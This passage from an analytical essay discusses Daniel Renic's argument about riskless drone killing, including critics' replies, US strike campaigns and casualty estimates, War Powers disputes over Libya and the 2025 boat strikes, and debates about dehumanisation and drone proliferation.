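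Vicars argues that if drone strikes lack something war requires, they are not war. People who use the rules of war to defend them are then arguing incoherently, but he doesn't see how an activity outside war could destabilise the rules for judging war. He prefers to class the strikes as international policing, in which each killing has to be justified separately, because American officials defended strikes by pointing to the threat that particular individuals posed.

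Renic and Vicars disagree less than this suggests. Renic worries that the United States is losing its ability to apply the standard judgements of just war theory to the people it targets, which concerns how a state uses the rules. Vicars agrees that people should be sceptical of warlike justifications for UAV-exclusive violence, and calls that position reasonable and even necessary. They disagree about whether the rules themselves are damaged too. Renic's argument doesn't explain how this would happen, but his defenders could reply that officials and soldiers learn what "combatant" means partly from how powerful states use the word. If a government keeps applying it to people who can't fight back against anyone, other governments may adopt the looser meaning. Only evidence about later practice could show whether this is happening, and even if it is, philosophers could still state the old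 rule accurately.

Vicars's solution also depends on mutual risk being part of what makes something a war. Kahn thought it was, but Omdurman counts against that view, since few people would deny that the British were at war there. If one-sided killing can still be war, the rules of war apply to it, and we still need to answer Renic's question about what those rules are based on. *Just War contra Drone Warfare* treats drone campaigns as war, condemns them under new interpretations of proportionality and the moral equality of combatants, and calls for a treaty banning all armed drones. Renic works with the existing theories and reaches a narrower conclusion.

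Calling the strikes policing does not make them easier to defend. As Kaempf notes, police prioritise arrest over killing, and a missile can't arrest anyone. Police may kill in an emergency, but that would not permit killing a man who is driving a lorry or sleeping in a camp. In *Drones, Risk, and Perpetual Force*, Christian Enemark (2014) considers whether drone strikes might be neither war nor law enforcement. They could fall under a separate set of principles for force short of war, known as *jus ad vim*, though this would work only if such force could be kept distinct from war. Enemark also suggests a category called "perpetual force", for violence that a state uses to manage risk and intends to continue indefinitely.

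## Drone strikes without ground troops and their consequences

The three American campaigns Renic has in mind lasted long enough that "perpetual force" fairly describes them. According to *Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones* (2023), the first American drone strike killed al-Qaeda's military chief, Mohammed Atef, in Afghanistan in 2001. A CIA drone killed six people in Yemen the next year, but regular strikes in Yemen and Somalia began only in 2011. The campaign in Pakistan ran from 2004 to 2018, almost entirely in the tribal areas along the Afghan border. Hudson, Owens and Callen describe how the drone campaign grew under Barack Obama and spread from Pakistan to Yemen.

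The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that counted the strikes until 2020, estimated that they had killed 2,500 to 4,000 people in Pakistan, including 420 to 970 civilians. It estimated 1,000 to 1,400 deaths in Yemen, including 170 to 230 civilians, and 1,200 to 1,400 in Somalia, including 10 to 100 civilians, though the Yemen and Somalia figures cover some attacks by other aircraft. In 2016 the Obama administration gave a far lower count of 64 to 116 civilian deaths in 473 strikes outside the main war zones. Part of the disagreement is about who was a civilian. Enemark (2023), in *Moralities of Drone Violence*, reports the accusation that Washington and London have not properly counted some of the dead as civilians.

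Renic chose these campaigns because the United States had no significant ground force in the three countries, whereas in Afghanistan and Iraq its drones flew above its own infantry. The war in Ukraine differs even more from these campaigns, because even a Ukrainian pilot in a bunker far behind the front-line crews whom Rebera and Wood describe would belong to an army that the Russians were attacking every day.

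The three campaigns fit Renic's category unevenly. Many of the fighters the CIA targeted in Pakistan crossed the border to attack American troops in Afghanistan. If the conflict zone includes both sides of the border, the two forces did endanger each other, and much of the Pakistani campaign looks like part of an ordinary war. Somalia raises a different doubt because several hundred American troops were there by the late 2010s, mostly advising Somali forces. According to *Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones*, it has become usual for local partners to do most of the fighting with drone support, while American troops stay out of direct combat as far as possible.

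Renic's definition doesn't make clear whether the danger to those partners counts. Enemark would count it, because he thinks drone violence can be warfare if the operator shares "vicariously" in the danger to allied troops or local civilians and the strike relieves that danger. But if a partner's risk were enough for Renic, a rich state could gain the right to kill by having other people's soldiers take the risk. Yemen is probably the clearest of Renic's three cases.

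### Who counted as a threat

Renic argues that relying solely on drone strikes left the United States less able to judge and respect the moral limits on its own force. He says officials stretched the notion of threat to cover low-level fighters. This could happen because a government without troops on the ground has to infer danger from intelligence, whereas an army in the field soon learns which enemies are dangerous by coming under fire. The government can then lower its standard for what counts as a threat without any effect on its soldiers.

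In the statements Renic cites, Obama and members of his administration gave a narrower justification, saying that the people they targeted posed a direct and significant threat to Americans and American interests. This justification fits a man planning to blow up an airliner, but it is harder to apply to "signature strikes", which target people because their behaviour matches certain signs of dangerousness. Enemark points out that being male, of military age and in a particular place does not make someone a member of an armed group. He is more troubled by "double-tap" strikes, in which the drone stays overhead and attacks the people who come to help the victims. He thinks this looks more like punishing sympathy for an enemy than removing a threat.

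The practice therefore went further than the stated grounds, but it is less clear that the safety of American forces was the cause. Officials can evidently stretch the idea of a threat even when their own forces are exposed. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani near Baghdad airport, while thousands of American troops were in Iraq and within range of Iranian missiles. Officials couldn't agree on whether he had posed an imminent threat. Enemark recounts that the secretary of state insisted he had, the defence secretary had seen no specific evidence that embassies were in jeopardy, and the attorney general called imminence "something of a red herring". President Trump said it didn't matter, because of Soleimani's "horrible past".

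### Libya, the boat strikes and "hostilities"

American officials have treated the safety of their forces as legally important, but have drawn almost the opposite conclusion from Renic's. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends American forces into "hostilities" must end them within 60 days unless Congress authorises him to continue. In 2011 the United States was bombing Libya as part of a NATO campaign to protect civilians, and Congress showed little interest in voting for it. As the deadline arrived, government lawyers concluded that the operation did not amount to hostilities. E-International Relations' *The Remote Warfare Paradox* quotes their reasoning that there was no sustained fighting or active exchange of fire, and no American ground troops, casualties "or a serious threat thereof". The lawyers also relied on the mission's limited scope and the low risk of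 escalation.

The lack of risk to American forces was a larger part of the case for the boat strikes that began in 2025. On 2 September that year, the American military attacked a vessel in the Caribbean and killed eleven people whom the government accused of drug trafficking. By the time the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit was approaching, it had made at least thirteen more attacks and killed more than sixty people, according to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder on War Powers Resolution 60-Day Clock for Boat Strikes*. A senior official told reporters that the law applied only to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* reproduces the official's statement that drones launched from naval ships were carrying out most of the strikes, and that the ships were too far away for the boats'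 crews to endanger anyone on board. Euronews (2025) reports that Elliot Gaiser, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, also thought the strikes were not hostilities.

*Efforts to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution and the Meaning of "Hostilities"* (2026), by the Washington-based Quaker lobbying group FCNL, notes that the administration was meanwhile describing the strikes as part of an armed conflict. It thus cited a state of war as permission to kill, and the absence of danger to its own forces as a reason not to ask Congress. If Renic is right, the second claim weakens the first, because people who can't threaten anyone in the attacking force are not obviously combatants in a war with it.

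The two claims don't strictly contradict each other. "Hostilities" is a term in one statute, and a lawyer could argue that Congress wrote it to stop presidents from drawing American soldiers into long wars, not to cover every use of force. FCNL answers that the framers of the Constitution left the president only a limited power of defence, which did not include lethal operations that were safe for Americans. The argument was still going on in December 2026, when Bert (2026), in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*, urged Congress to end the strikes through the annual defence bill. Bert is a retired rear admiral in the US Coast Guard, which ordinarily stops drug smugglers by boarding their boats.

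*The Remote Warfare Paradox* predicts that remote methods will make democracies more willing to fight, because voters have less reason to object when they lose nobody. Enemark quotes Obama conceding part of this in 2013, when he said that secrecy about drone strikes can spare the government the public scrutiny it would face if it sent troops. But leaders can also find it easier to hold back when none of their own people are in danger. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike that might have killed 150 people, and explained that there had been no man or woman in the aircraft.

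### "A gardener's vision"

Renic predicts two bad effects of radical asymmetry, the first being that the stronger side comes to see its enemies as less than human. The title of his 2018 article, *A gardener's vision*, recalls the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who argued in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) that modern states treat society as a garden to design and certain people as weeds. A gardener removes weeds without hating or fighting them, and removes them again when they grow back. People involved in American counterterrorism have used similar images. In 2012 Bruce Riedel, a former CIA analyst who had advised Obama, compared the drone to a lawnmower, because the grass grows back as soon as you stop mowing.

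Renic supports the claim with evidence from American policy, policymakers' remarks and the experience of an airman who worked with drones. Vicars considers this too little evidence. He points out that people have dehumanised their enemies in every kind of war, and that some people are much more prone to it than others. He adds that a little dehumanisation may even be necessary, since someone who kept the victim's full humanity in mind would probably suffer for it. Vicars thinks Renic needs to show that fighting only with drones makes operators so much worse that they kill wantonly.

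Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who has flown drones and has a doctorate in philosophy, argues in *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* that drone crews are physically distant from their targets but visually close to them. He says they watch the battlefield directly and can use their judgement much as if they were nearer. Christopher Coyne, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, thinks Chapa shows convincingly that crews do not generally have the supposed "PlayStation mentality" of treating killing as a video game.

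Enemark quotes a British crew member's story that shows how this closeness can make a remote crew more careful than a soldier nearer the danger. Before sunrise, the crew saw a man leave a compound and start digging. A soldier on the ground thought he was planting a bomb and began seeking permission to strike. The crew disagreed and watched the man for an hour, until there was enough light to see that he was sowing a small patch of ground.

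Drone crews also make terrible mistakes. In August 2021, an American drone in Kabul killed an aid worker whom the military had misidentified, along with nine members of his family. But that strike gives little support to Renic's argument about killing without risk, because the American troops still at the city's airport were expecting another attack. A suicide bomber had killed thirteen American service members there three days earlier.

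Chapa's evidence answers a charge against drone crews, but much of Renic's evidence concerns policy. An attentive and humane crew can carry out a policy that treats people as weeds, because someone else has decided which signs of dangerousness are sufficient grounds for killing. *Individualized and Yet Dehumanized?* (Gholiagha, 2015) takes two common observations about such killing, that it makes war more personal and that it makes war less human, and finds that both apply to the American programmes. One theme is the language of the "target", which can refer to a particular man while leaving out everything about him except the reason for killing him.

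*The Limits of Recognition* raises a problem for both sides of this dispute. Many opponents of drones assume that operators could not go on killing if they truly recognised the humanity of the people on their screens. But operators may understand perfectly well what they are doing, and may be less good than these opponents assume. If so, operators who watch their targets carefully will not necessarily show restraint, and those who lack restraint have not necessarily dehumanised their targets. Renic later took up related concerns in *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article with Elke Schwarz on autonomous weapons and systematic killing.

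Coyne cites the journalist David Rohde, whom the Taliban held prisoner for seven months. Rohde found it impossible to tell from the ground whom a circling drone was following, so everyone who could hear it had reason to be afraid, including people the crew did not intend to harm.

### Turning on civilians

Renic also predicts that the weaker side will attack civilians. A group that can't reach enemy soldiers will impose risk where it can, and civilians are usually easier to reach. He does not excuse this behaviour. Vicars remarks that Renic supports the prediction with logic more than with evidence.

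Vicars also thinks Renic may have the order of events backwards. Al-Qaeda murdered thousands of civilians before any American drone fired a missile at it, and the United States began hunting its members from the air because of those murders. Vicars sees no reason to think that such groups would stop attacking civilians if American soldiers came within range. The record in Iraq supports him, since insurgents there had well over a hundred thousand American troops to attack and still bombed markets and mosques.

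That is a good reply to the claim that drones created terrorism, but Renic's argument requires only the weaker claim that they increase it. Some evidence for this comes from Pakistan, where drone strikes in the tribal areas were associated with later terrorist attacks in the cities. The association doesn't show that the attackers lacked military targets, because Pakistani soldiers and police were within easy reach. The attackers may have wanted to show their supporters that they could still fight.

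Faisal Shahzad, who tried to set off a car bomb in Times Square in 2010, comes closer to what Renic describes. He had trained with the Pakistani Taliban, and when he pleaded guilty he said that attacks on the United States would continue until it stopped its drone strikes in Somalia, Yemen and Pakistan. But he also demanded that it leave Iraq and Afghanistan, where it had large armies on the ground. His grievance was about American force in Muslim countries, whether or not it put Americans at risk.

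### Law, imitation and the book's reception

If Renic is right about the widening gap between law and morality, a state can obey the laws of war completely and still kill people it has no moral right to kill.

The size of the gap depends on whether the laws of war apply. Agnès Callamard, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, doubted that they were the right standard for the killing of Soleimani, because neither the United States nor Iran seemed to think they were at war. She judged the strike by human rights law and found that it had arbitrarily violated his right to life. If human rights law also governs strikes in places like Yemen, the law is already strict and the problem is that states ignore it. For strikes that are part of a war, Enemark suggests that states with drones voluntarily adopt a narrower standard for targets. They would spare people who do only political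 or administrative work for the enemy, and those who raise money but never take up arms.

Renic also warns that other states may acquire the same advantage and use it against anyone they choose to call "criminal". Armed drones have spread. Enemark describes a first drone age, from 2001, in which only the United States, Britain and Israel used them, and a second that began in 2015. Pakistan carried out its first strike that September, and Nigeria, Iran and Turkey followed in 2016. When Enemark was writing, the British organisation Drone Wars reported that fourteen states had conducted drone strikes and fifteen more were close to being able to do so.

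Most countries new to armed drones have not used them in the way Renic objects to. Pakistan and Nigeria struck insurgents on their own territory, where their soldiers were also fighting, and France first used an armed drone to help commandos under attack in Mali. The United Arab Emirates came closer to the American model when it flew Chinese-made drones against the government side in Libya's civil war, although it was supporting a Libyan army on the ground. The American campaign against boats whose crews the US government accuses of a crime is so far the closest match to what Renic warned about.

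Reviewers have mostly treated the book with respect. R. P. Lorenzo, in a *CHOICE* review quoted by the bookseller Abbey's, highly recommended it to general readers as well as specialists. In 2021, Renic and Michael Boyle, who wrote *The Drone Age*, reviewed each other's books in *Perspectives on Politics*. Renic also published a *Response to Michael J. Boyle's Review of Asymmetric Killing* (2021).

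Vicars rejects the claim that one-sided killing makes the rules of war incoherent, but he calls the book "insightful, if imperfect" and thinks its systematic method is worth copying. He complains that Renic indirectly conflates asymmetry with immorality and exaggerates how much technology influences the people who use it. He also observes that Renic takes no side among the rival theories of just war and asks only that the theory be coherent. Vicars considers coherence a significant demand, though he adds that just war theory and international law both contain conflicting principles and remain usable because critics keep exposing the contradictions and working them out.
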